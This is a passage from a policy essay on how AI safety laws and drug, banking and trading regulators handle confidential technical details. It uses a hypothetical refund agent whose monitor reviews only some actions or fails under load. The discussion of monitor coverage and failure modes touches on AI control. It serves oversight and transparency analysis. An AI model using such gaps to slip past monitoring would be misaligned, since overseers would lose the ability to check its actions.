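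New York's law is stronger in two other ways. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk, while California's requires only a description of the developer's approach. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write new reporting rules, and it specifically mentions having developers send their frameworks to that office. The office might use this power to collect unredacted copies, though the law doesn't require it to.

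### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would give auditors and officials much more access than either state law. It would set three levels of duties and require the larger developers to pay for outside audits.

A large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, including scaffolding if the framework relied on it. But the developer could require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying, much as courts do when they let experts inspect source code.

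The largest developers would also need ongoing assessments from a federally licensed organisation. Any confidentiality rules for these assessments would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the assessor would have to report any material limit on its access. The assessor would send each report to the developer and the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it before the official saw it.

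The bill would allow more kinds of redaction in public versions than California does. Developers could also remove information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a phrase that could cover monitors, permission tables and much of the rest of a scaffold, even parts that weren't secret enough to be trade secrets. The refund company's $100 limit would be an example, if the bill applied to it.

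However, a developer would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions. If the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction in a licensed assessor's report was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redaction and could read the full report in private. Journalists and researchers couldn't request a review.

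The bill's drafting isn't entirely consistent. One clause gives officials only a redacted version of the annual audit report, while the general rule on redactions seems to entitle the Under Secretary to the original. The bill also exempts the licensed assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act but not the other unredacted copies, which the government would have to protect under the existing exemption for confidential business information.

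Industry groups objected to an earlier draft from June. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, as saying that the draft's auditing and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". More people would hold the secrets, and METR's security incidents show that even a careful evaluator can lose control of data. But the July bill applies its audit duties only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so few small companies would have to comply.

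Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill and that it has two rivals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators could read a scaffold without taking a copy away, and any who were federal employees could go to prison for leaking it.

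Anthropic has also circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Evaluators under the bill wouldn't need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weak, and the lack of licences could also be a problem for developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor that broke its confidentiality duties could lose its licence and with it much of its business.

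None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Does it reach scaffolding? | Who gets the unredacted version? | Who can check the redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Probably, where the Commission needs it to evaluate a model | The Commission, on request | The Commission |
| SB 53 | Only through general descriptions of safeguards | No official automatically | The state Attorney General, in an investigation or lawsuit |
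| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only through descriptions of safeguards, in more detail | No official automatically, but the new office could require it | The state Attorney General, in an investigation or lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes, where an auditor reasonably needs it | Auditors and the Under Secretary | The Under Secretary |

### The White House's unpublished framework

The White House has a process for reviewing advanced models, but the public can't read the rules. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. The framework was also expected to cover confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure agreements, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Officials reviewed the finished version with selected companies and planned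 to share the details only with participants.

In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

There is good reason to keep some of the tests secret, and the order classifies the process for measuring models' cyberattack skills. The reason for keeping the confidentiality rules secret is less clear, because a company could read them without learning any other company's secrets. While the rules stay private, outsiders can't tell whether the government may examine scaffolding or only models, or what a developer may withhold.

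### What an outsider would learn about the refund agent

The refund company hasn't trained a frontier model, so SB 53 doesn't apply to it. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't apply either, because the company only builds on a model it rents. The model's supplier is probably subject to both.

| Information | Under SB 53 | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a customer is dealing with an AI | No disclosure | The company must tell customers unless it is obvious |
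| The rented model's intended uses | The supplier publishes them | The supplier tells the refund company |
| The supplier's tests for catastrophic or systemic risks | The supplier publishes a summary, perhaps with redactions | The Commission can get the details; the public may get a summary |
| The fraud patterns and the rest of the prompt | No disclosure | No disclosure |
| The $100 limit, and whether code enforces it | No disclosure | No disclosure |
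| What happens when the monitor fails | No disclosure | No disclosure |

A shop that read everything these laws made public would learn something about the rented model but almost nothing about the agent. It might even mistake a reassuring report on whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon for evidence that the agent won't pay fraudulent claims, though the two are unrelated.

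The result would be much the same if the supplier sold the refund agent itself. SB 53 would still cover only catastrophic risks, and thousands of wrongly paid refunds wouldn't come close to its $1 billion damage threshold. In Europe, the AI Office could supervise the agent but would have few duties to enforce.

That may be a reasonable choice by legislators, because a faulty refund agent costs shops money and they can protect themselves by asking for an audit before they buy. The gap is more worrying for agents that the largest developers run internally with access to the developers' own code and servers. The frameworks must cover those agents, but the public sees only the developer's description of the permissions and monitors that contain them.

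### Whether self-judged redactions make the duties empty

Suppose the refund company's supplier publishes a framework under SB 53. The framework says that a monitor reviews the actions of AI agents working inside the company. The next sentence says that the monitor reads only one action in ten, but the supplier redacts that sentence and notes that it removed "operational details" to protect cybersecurity.

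A critic could fairly call this an empty duty. The supplier alone decided that the sentence was sensitive, and the note is too vague for any reader to challenge. The Attorney General doesn't receive the original and has no particular reason to ask for it. Even if the state won a lawsuit, it could collect at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the law's top category. Under the AI Act, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million.

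Defenders of the law can reply that the supplier must keep the redacted sentence, which could be used as evidence against it. California's Attorney General can subpoena documents in an investigation, so the supplier couldn't count on keeping the sentence secret. If the redaction wasn't "necessary", the published framework would be non-compliant. Removing the sentence might also violate a separate ban on materially misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, since most readers would assume that the monitor reads everything.

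The law also helps the state learn about bad redactions. Developers can't punish employees who work on serious safety risks for telling the Attorney General that they reasonably believe the developer has broken the law. An engineer who knew about the one-in-ten rule could therefore report it. An outside auditor who had seen the same sentence would have to rely on weaker rules, because this protection covers only employees.

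The duty is enforceable, as its defenders say, but enforcement depends on someone first suspecting a problem. A safety incident could prompt an investigation, though developers have to report only the most serious ones. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the reporting duty because, as Goyal and colleagues explain, the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Without an incident or an informant, the unredacted originals could stay unexamined in the supplier's files for five years and then be discarded.

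Legislators could fix much of this with little extra work by requiring developers to send the unredacted version to an official when they publish the redacted one, as the FRONTIER Act would. The official could review a random tenth of the redactions each year, which would give developers a reason to be careful with all of them. However, one government office would then hold every large developer's secrets, making it an attractive target for hackers. The official could avoid this risk by reading the originals on the developers' premises instead.

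Keeping an unredacted original does not preserve information that the developer never wrote down. The supplier could have avoided the redaction by writing only that it "uses monitoring where appropriate". Readers would then have seen no redaction to question, and the Attorney General would have found no fuller version. New York makes this harder by requiring developers to describe safeguards in detail, and its new office could go further by listing facts that every framework must contain, such as the share of agents' actions that a monitor reviews.

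## How drug regulators handle manufacturers' secrets

Under SB 53, a developer can release a model without showing any official what it cut from its published documents. A drug company in the United States can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the drug's trial results and a full description of how it is made. In return, the FDA keeps the manufacturing methods secret. For most of its history, the FDA also kept secret its reasons for refusing drugs, which is much harder to defend.

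### A US application from filing to approval

A company that has developed a migraine tablet must file the items listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 C.F.R. Subpart B*, including a summary, five or six technical sections, tables of patient data, drug samples and labelling. The technical sections cover manufacturing, animal studies, how the body absorbs the drug, the clinical trials and the statistics.

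The manufacturing section is the nearest equivalent to a scaffold's source code. It lists the ingredients and their amounts, each production step, and the tests that every batch must pass. The company must include even the steps it keeps secret.

According to the rules on CustomsMobile, the summary must meet the editorial standards of a scientific journal, and the FDA may use it to prepare a public document when approving the drug. So the company writes a nearly publishable account of its evidence alongside the confidential one.

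The company also prepares a "field copy" for the FDA's inspectors, who visit the factory to check that it makes the tablet as the application describes. They can watch production, read batch records and compare raw laboratory results with the figures in the application. An auditor who reads a copy of the refund agent's code in a locked room can't make that comparison.

According to *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (Ulrich and Lurie, 2025), a consumer group's report, the FDA won't even confirm during its review that an application exists unless the company has already disclosed it. This keeps few applications secret, because companies themselves announced 97.6% of the applications for new drugs and biological products filed in 2016. The main exception to the FDA's silence is when it consults an outside advisory committee, which may discuss large amounts of summary data in public.

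After approving a drug, the FDA posts a package of documents on its website, including its reviewers' reports. According to the FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, the full safety and effectiveness data generally become available later, once the FDA could approve a generic copy of the drug.

| Material | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| The application's existence | Secret unless the company has disclosed it | Public |
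| Summary of safety and effectiveness | Secret, except what an advisory committee discusses | Public |
| Full safety and effectiveness data | Secret | Generally available once a generic copy is possible |
| Manufacturing methods and exact formula | Secret | Secret |

The FDA's definition of a trade secret explains the last row. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a trade secret must relate directly to the "productive process". The FDA's rules also protect confidential commercial information, as does Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act.

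Section 331(j) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code also bans revealing a trade secret method or process learned through an application or an inspection, or using it for one's own advantage. The ban covers "any person", so it could reach a contractor whom the general ban in section 1905 might miss. But it protects only methods and processes, not trial results. Under another section of the U.S. Code, the FDA can agree to share these secrets with a foreign government only after certifying that the government can protect them.

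### The drug master file

The migraine company may not know its whole manufacturing process, because it might buy the active ingredient from a supplier that won't tell customers how it makes it. The FDA still needs that information to judge the tablet. The supplier can therefore put it in a drug master file, which the FDA can read and the customer can't. Section 314.420 of the FDA's rules, reproduced by FindLaw, governs these files. The process works roughly like this:

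1. The supplier files a description of its process with the FDA.
2. It authorises the migraine company, in writing, to rely on particular pages of the file. It can limit the permission to one drug.
3. The migraine company refers to those pages in its application instead of describing the process.
4. The FDA reads the file as part of its review of the application.
5. If a reviewer thinks that a harmful solvent might remain in the ingredient, the FDA sends the details to the supplier. It tells the migraine company only the general subject of the problem.
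6. The supplier answers the FDA directly. If it changes anything in the file, it must notify every customer that relies on that information.

An FDA (2025) presentation explains that the law doesn't require master files and that the FDA can't open one without a letter of authorisation. The FDA ordinarily reads a master file only when an application refers to it, and it never approves or disapproves the file itself, so filing one doesn't prove that the process is safe.

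The customer therefore depends on a process it can't see. In 2011, Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese supplier of the blood pressure drug valsartan, approved a process change that created a probable carcinogen in the ingredient. The problem became known in 2018, after a customer noticed an unexplained result in its own tests. Secrecy probably wasn't the main cause, because the supplier had failed to assess the risk properly. But a customer that relied entirely on the supplier's file would have had no reason to look for contamination.

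### A master file for the refund agent

Something similar could work for AI agents, because several companies often contribute to one agent and each keeps secrets from the others. For example, if a law required shops to get an agency's approval before letting an AI agent pay refunds, a shop would apply and three companies would supply the information.

| Company | What it files | Who else sees it |
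|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Safety tests and the design of its built-in filters | Only the agency |
| Refund company | Prompt, permission table, routing code and monitor | The agency; the model provider also receives the prompt with each request |
| Shop | Fraud losses, and how its employees approve large refunds | Only the agency |

The model provider and the refund company would each authorise the shop to rely on its file. An examiner might then find that the routing program pays refunds when the monitor doesn't respond within five seconds. The agency would send that detail to the refund company, but tell the shop only that it had a question about monitoring. The refund company would change the code to hold those refunds, update its file and notify every shop that relied on it.

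The shop would get an agent that an expert had examined, without learning the fraud rules. The refund company could also use the same file for all its customers. If 200 shops each hired an auditor instead, the company would have to trust up to 200 auditors with its secrets.

The refund company would still need a contract that stopped the model provider from using the prompt to build a rival product.

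Frequent scaffold updates would cause more trouble. A drug's manufacturing process can stay much the same for years. A company needs FDA approval before making a major change to it, must notify the FDA of a moderate one, and only has to mention a minor one in an annual report. If the refund company updated its scaffold every week and notified 200 shops each time, it would send 10,400 notices a year, most of them about trivial edits.

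The agency could sort scaffold changes in the same way. It could also approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices that use AI. The refund company might get permission to add fraud patterns whenever it liked, as long as the monitor still passed an agreed test, but it would need new approval to raise the $100 limit.

An examiner also learns little from separate files about how the parts behave together. The FDA has a similar concern about biological products, such as vaccines and antibodies, because small differences in manufacturing can change them. It expects the licence holder to know and control the process, so it generally doesn't let an application rely on a master file for the main ingredient. FDA's *Biologics License Applications and Master Files* keeps an exception for certain older products.

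In this respect, an AI agent may be more like a vaccine than a tablet. Gringras found that the same scaffold can affect two models in opposite ways, so the agency would need to test the finished agent. It would probably also have to make the refund company responsible for the result, since the shop knows too little about the model or the scaffold.

The biggest difference is that no US agency approves refund agents. Drug suppliers file their secrets voluntarily because their customers can't sell a drug without the FDA's approval. A model provider has no such reason to open its files for one small shop. A private auditor could take the FDA's place if enough shops refused to buy agents it hadn't examined, but the provider could still refuse the audit.

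### What Europe publishes

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, also keeps manufacturing processes secret, but it publishes far more of the evidence on whether drugs are safe and effective.

Under Policy 0070, which took effect in 2015, the EMA publishes the clinical reports in a company's application after the decision on the drug, even if the company withdrew the application or the drug was refused. These reports, which often run to thousands of pages, describe how the company ran each trial and what it found, but they don't include the manufacturing section.

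The EMA starts from the position that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential. A company can propose redactions, but it must explain how publishing each passage would harm its legitimate economic interests, and the EMA decides. The company can't redact anything that is already public. It also removes or disguises details that could identify patients. Readers have to agree not to use the reports to get a competing drug approved.

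Companies evidently asked the EMA for much more secrecy than they could justify. In the first year of publication, the agency accepted only 24% of the redactions they proposed on commercial grounds. About 0.01% of the 1.3 million pages it published contained a commercial redaction.

By April 2021, the EMA had released data on 147 products and Canada's regulator on 73, according to figures that Ulrich and Lurie cite. The FDA had proactively released this kind of report for one. It had hoped companies would volunteer nine for a pilot project, but they were reluctant, and the agency ended the project in 2020.

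Publication also takes a lot of work. The EMA suspended Policy 0070 in late 2018 because it was moving from London to Amsterdam and was short of staff. It later made an exception for COVID-19 drugs, and in 2023 it resumed the policy, starting with drugs that contain new active substances.

### The PTC Therapeutics case

The EMA also releases documents on request, and the American company PTC Therapeutics went to court to block one such release. PTC made Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a severe muscle-wasting disease. In 2015, another drug company asked the EMA for the report on one of PTC's clinical trials.

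The EMA agreed to release most of the report. It redacted batch numbers, the method for measuring the drug's concentration, PTC's discussions with the FDA about the trial's design, and dates that could identify patients. PTC argued that the EMA should have presumed the whole report confidential, because a competitor could use it as a guide to getting its own drug approved.

The EU's General Court ruled against PTC in 2018, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in January 2020. The courts held that the EMA could examine the report passage by passage instead of presuming that all of it was confidential. To keep a passage secret, PTC had to identify it and show how its release would specifically harm the company's commercial interests, rather than give a general warning about competitors.

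PTC's argument had some force. Advocate General Hogan, one of the court's advisers, had recommended ruling in PTC's favor, and a trial report can save a rival time even if no single sentence in it is a trade secret. But PTC's approach would have hidden the evidence that doctors and patients needed to judge the drug.

Under the court's approach, the refund company couldn't withhold an entire test report just because two pages quoted the monitor's instructions. It would have to identify those pages and explain how a rival or a fraudster could use them.

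### Reboxetine

The antidepressant reboxetine is a good example of the harm that unpublished trials can do. Several European countries approved it from 1997. When Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care tried to assess it, the manufacturer, Pfizer, at first refused to provide a full list of its trials. The institute said publicly that it couldn't confirm any benefit without the missing data, and Pfizer then handed over most of it.

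The institute's researchers published their results in the *British Medical Journal* in 2010. They found 13 suitable trials with 4,098 patients, but the data on 3,033 of them (74%) had never been published. The published trials overstated reboxetine's benefit compared with a placebo by up to 115%. With all the data included, reboxetine was not significantly better than a placebo, and more patients taking it had side effects.

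Britain's regulator reviewed the evidence in 2011 and kept reboxetine on the market, though others concluded that the drug was useless. Either way, doctors had prescribed it for more than a decade without seeing most of the evidence.

The FDA had declined to approve reboxetine, which might have warned European doctors. However, its rules at the time generally kept its reasons confidential.

### The FDA's refusal letters

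When the FDA can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. Until recently, the company usually decided how much of the letter to make public.

In a 2015 analysis described in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned only 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons, or about 14%. According to Ulrich and Lurie, companies also disclosed only 15.5% of the 103 letters the FDA sent from 2008 to 2017 after finding an application too incomplete to review.

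In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, most of them about drugs it had later approved. That September, it released 89 more about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly.

Some companies then became more open. Disc, a biotechnology company, published the FDA's letter when it announced in February 2026 that the agency had refused to approve its drug bitopertin, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. Companies also have a new reason to be careful about what they say, because investors can compare it with what the FDA wrote. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warned that discrepancies could be used in lawsuits.

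The FDA's policy of publishing drug rejection letters has been unstable. The agency paused it in April 2026 after the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition for an unnamed drug company. In July, days after confirming the pause, it published 14 letters, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reported. On 2 October, the FDA renewed its commitment to openness about its decisions in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). But by 12 November it appeared to have paused the releases again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

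The critics have a fairly strong legal argument. Under its own rules, the FDA won't disclose an unapproved application that the company hasn't acknowledged, and publishing a refusal letter discloses the application. Ulrich and Lurie support releasing the letters but think the FDA should change its rules first. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA planned to propose such a change in October 2026, but notes that agencies often miss these target dates. The new rule would still require the FDA to redact trade secrets.

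The petition called for the FDA to stop publishing the letters immediately (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). It also included a complaint that earlier letters had contained confidential details the FDA should have redacted, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). Its more modest request was that companies get notice and a chance to propose redactions before publication. The EMA already gives companies that chance with clinical reports, and doing the same at the FDA would probably prevent some mistakes without ending the policy.

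Staffing could be as big an obstacle as the law. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, considered releasing the letters but decided against it. He later said that the problem had been the number of people needed to redact the letters, and never the industry's objections.

### Whether secrecy makes companies candid

Drug companies argue that confidentiality helps the FDA as well as them. A company that expects rivals and investors to read its correspondence may ask fewer questions, put less in writing and wait longer before raising a problem. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that publishing refusal letters for unapproved drugs is unlawful. RAPS's *Expert* reported the related concern that publishing them may hinder discussions between companies and the FDA.

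This is plausible for information that a company doesn't have to provide, such as an early doubt about a trial's design. It is less convincing for trial results and manufacturing methods, because the FDA can refuse approval if they are missing, and a company that lies about them commits a crime. Companies have also kept applying to the EMA even though it publishes their clinical reports, which counts against the argument. But those are finished reports, so this is weak evidence of how openly companies would talk if the EMA published its conversations with them.

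Secrecy may have made companies more candid with the FDA, but it also let them tell everyone else much less. When the FDA refused a drug, patients considering a trial of a similar one couldn't learn why, and other companies could repeat the same mistakes. Christopher Morten's proposal to show secrets to selected outsiders would help researchers find such problems, but patients and doctors would still depend on what the researchers could publish.

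Confidentiality is easier to justify in voluntary AI audits than in drug regulation, because the auditor can't block sales of the agent and depends more on the company's cooperation. If the refund company's engineer mentions that the monitor fails during the Christmas rush, the auditor has good reason to keep the engineer's name and exact words private, but that doesn't justify hiding the result of a test that confirms the failure. If the company were allowed to disclose only that the audit had "identified opportunities for improvement", shops would know as little as the investors who relied on drug companies' press releases.

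## How financial supervisors handle confidential information

A US bank generally may not publish what its examiners tell it, whereas a drug company may publish the letter in which the FDA refuses to approve its drug. Bank examiners can look at nearly everything inside a bank, but the agency that employs them controls the release of their findings, so depositors and investors seldom learn them.

### What examiners see and what a bank may repeat

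The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the states supervise most of the others. Most banks get a full examination every 12 or 18 months, while teams of examiners monitor the largest banks all year. A bank can't refuse an examiner access to a file on the grounds that it contains a trade secret.

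Suppose a bank uses the refund company's agent to settle disputed card payments. An examiner could ask the bank for the agent's prompt, permission table and logs. The Bank Service Company Act also lets the agencies examine some companies that do work for banks, so the refund company might have to show them its routing code, even though the AI laws don't cover it.

The information the examiners collect and the conclusions they reach become "confidential supervisory information". The Federal Reserve defines this as nonpublic information exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act's Exemption 8, which covers records related to the examination of financial institutions. Exemption 8 is easier for an agency to use than Exemption 4 because it doesn't depend on whether the bank kept the information private. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, the information remains the Board's property.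 With some exceptions, nobody may pass it on without written permission from the Board's general counsel. The OCC (2024) has had a similar rule.

The bank keeps control of its own secrets after sharing them with examiners. In a proposal to revise its rules, the OCC (2026) gives the example of a business plan. The copy the bank sends to its examiners is confidential supervisory information, but the original on the bank's computers isn't, so the bank can use or share the original as it likes. The same would be true of the refund agent's prompt. But if an examiner wrote to the bank that the agent's monitor fails every December, the bank couldn't show that letter to customers.

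It might not even be able to show the letter to the refund company, which would have to fix the fault. The OCC's current exceptions cover lawyers, auditors and some consultants, but don't clearly cover a software supplier. Banks have complained that the rules make it harder to deal with supervisors' concerns. The Federal Reserve has been more flexible since its *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) stopped requiring banks to get approval before sharing findings with their service providers.

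### Privileged documents

Banks can give their supervisors a confidential memo from their lawyers and still withhold it from opponents in a lawsuit. AI developers lack this protection. A company that gives such a memo to an outsider usually loses the right to withhold it in litigation. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question won't let a company waive attorney-client privilege for one outsider and keep it against everyone else.

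Congress made an exception for bank supervisors in 2006. Under section 1828(x) of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, a person who gives privileged information to a banking agency during supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. A bank could therefore show its examiner a legal memo on whether the refund agent misleads customers without losing the right to withhold it from customers who later sued.

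A developer that showed the same memo to a hired auditor would risk losing legal privilege, even with a confidentiality agreement, because such an agreement protects trade secrets much better than it protects privilege. Legislators could extend the banking rule to AI auditors with little harm to anyone else. People suing the company would lose nothing, because they couldn't have obtained the memo if it had stayed in the lawyers' files.

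### Changes in 2026

The OCC now thinks its secrecy rules are too strict. Its August 2026 proposal would let a bank share confidential supervisory information without approval in six situations. Recipients would include affiliates, service providers, candidates for senior jobs and possible merger partners, mostly under confidentiality agreements. Under the proposal, the refund company could see the examiner's letter if it were incorporated in the United States, had a written contract with the bank and needed the information for its work.

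The proposal would also generally open records to public request after 25 years and would remove a reference to criminal penalties that the OCC thinks has discouraged lawful sharing. The FDIC published a similar proposal in June, and both agencies took comments until 5 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

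Neither agency proposes to let banks publish examination reports. The OCC argues that publicity could drive away customers, cause bank runs and make banks less open with examiners.

The agencies have also had trouble keeping banks' secrets themselves. The OCC told Congress that intruders had gained access to highly sensitive information about banks' finances, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). More than a year later, in July 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC issued their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), in which they promise to tell affected banks about a material breach within 72 hours of establishing it. Examiners will also consider reading the most sensitive files, such as network diagrams and detailed security test results, at the bank or on its systems, or accepting redacted versions.

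This resembles the reading room for source code, except that the examiners decide how to handle sensitive files. The bank can say which files it considers too sensitive to copy, but the examiners can still take a copy if they need one for their records.

Supervisors have been slower to decide what to ask about AI agents. In April 2026, the three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which covers how banks test and control the models they rely on. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also excludes ordinary rule-based software, so it covers neither the refund agent's language model nor its permission table. Examiners also cannot criticise a bank for departing from the guidance.

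*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that examiners had nevertheless begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

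In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI. The framework suggests that banks record which data and systems an agent may access, what actions it could take and when a person must review them, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). These records would cover much of what a permission table contains. The OCC (2026) observes that a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. But the framework isn't binding on banks, and weaknesses that examiners find in an agent will normally stay confidential.

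### Regulation AT

The closest precedent for a dispute over scaffolding comes from the futures markets, where firms use secret programs that trade without a human approving each order. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost and recovered about 1,000 points within 20 minutes. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wanted to know more about the algorithms involved in such events.

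In December 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Along with rules on testing and risk controls, the proposal would have required certain trading firms to keep their source code and show it to CFTC staff on request. The staff would not have needed a subpoena or the commissioners' approval, according to a memo by the law firm Cadwalader (2016).

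Trading firms and technology companies outside the industry objected strongly. Their main argument was that a firm can refuse a subpoena and force the agency to persuade a federal judge, but has no such recourse against a staff request. They also doubted that the CFTC could keep the code safe from thieves, who could use it to copy a firm's strategy or trade against it.

The CFTC offered a compromise in November 2016. Its staff could get source code only through a subpoena or a "special call", a demand for information in the course of routine market oversight, and the commissioners would have to vote to approve either one. WilmerHale's *CFTC Revises Proposed Reg AT* (2016) reports that firms that traded with another company's software could also obtain a certificate of compliance from the supplier and check that it was accurate.

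The commissioners released the revised proposal by two votes to one. FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, reported that Christopher Giancarlo voted no mainly because the agency could still get source code without a subpoena. The association's president, Walt Lukken, made the same complaint in Markets Media's *CFTC Source Code Proposal Raises Grave Concerns*. Requiring commissioners to vote on access would have stopped a curious employee from browsing a firm's code, but everyone voting would still have belonged to the agency that wanted to see it.

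Giancarlo had a good point about independent review, but a subpoena usually comes with an investigation, after something has gone wrong. The special call was a tool for routine oversight. A regulator that must wait for evidence of wrongdoing can't easily inspect a program to prevent an accident.

The CFTC received 27 comment letters on the revision and never adopted it. In June 2020, under new leadership, it voted three to two to withdraw Regulation AT. It decided not to make firms reveal source code "absent a subpoena" (CFTC, 2020). Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the earlier plan a "likely unconstitutional overreach", according to JD Supra's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz, who voted against withdrawal, conceded that parts of the plan had been a problem.

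In place of Reg AT, the CFTC proposed three principles that mainly concern exchanges. Eventus' *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT and Approves Electronic Trading Proposal* lists them as safeguards against market disruption, pre-trade controls on electronic orders, and prompt notice to the CFTC of significant disruptions. The CFTC adopted them that December. Exchanges can stop a dangerous order without knowing why a program sent it, much as a permission table can block an AI agent from issuing a refund.

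### The European rule on trading algorithms

The European Union took a different approach in MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, which has applied since January 2018. Under Article 17, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national supervisor. The supervisor can require a description of the firm's strategies, the limits on its systems, its main risk controls and details of its tests. It can do so regularly or at any time, without a court order.

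The article lets the supervisor request "further information" about the trading and the systems used for it. It doesn't mention source code, but a determined supervisor might use this power to ask for it. A more detailed EU regulation requires firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once and to record every material change to their software, including who made it, who approved it and when.

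| Rule | What the supervisor could get | What it needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation AT, 2015 proposal | Source code | A request from its staff |
| Regulation AT, 2016 revision | Source code | A vote by the commissioners for a subpoena or special call |
| CFTC's position since 2020 | Source code | A subpoena |
| MiFID II | Descriptions of strategies, limits, controls and tests, with further information on request | A request from the national supervisor |

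For most questions about orchestration logic, the European model looks better. A supervisor with a few dozen technical staff could read a ten-page description of the refund agent, including what happens when the monitor fails, but probably not every version of its code. The company would disclose less, and the record of changes would suit a scaffold that it updates every week.

The weakness is that a firm can describe only what it believes about its own software. The refund company's engineers, for example, would have described the $100 limit they had mistakenly left out of the permission table, and a supervisor who read only the description would have believed them.

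Reading the source code doesn't always solve this either. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth, which still had an obsolete program. That program sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. To find the fault, a supervisor would have had to check what was running on each server, because neither a description nor a clean copy of the new code would have revealed it.

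A sensible rule for orchestration logic would therefore combine the two. The supervisor would routinely receive the description, limits, test results and record of changes. It could also read the code behind a particular safeguard on the company's live system, in random checks and when logs did not match the description. To answer Giancarlo's objection, the law could let the company take a disputed request to a judge within a few days. The supervisor would rarely need the fraud patterns or a copy of the whole program.

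### Secrecy with a deadline

In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the companies audited. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private at first, and under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 they stay private if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report.

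This gives a firm a strong reason to fix problems, since doing so can keep an embarrassing finding secret. But the public can wait much longer than a year to see findings that are published. The PCAOB issued a report on Deloitte in May 2008 and published its criticisms of the firm's quality controls in October 2011, about 41 months later. Publication can take this long because the board needs time to judge the fixes and a firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review the board's decision.

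An AI auditor could use the same idea with a shorter deadline. If it found that the refund agent pays out when the monitor fails, it might give the company 60 days to change the code before publishing the finding. Twelve months would be far too long because the software changes weekly and shops would lose money until the code was fixed.

Who judged the repair would also matter. The PCAOB is independent of the firms it inspects, but an auditor that hopes to keep the refund company as a client might accept a poor fix. If a good fix kept the finding secret forever, a shop that had already paid fraudulent claims would never learn why. The auditor could avoid this by eventually publishing every serious finding and using the deadline only to decide when.

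### Silicon Valley Bank

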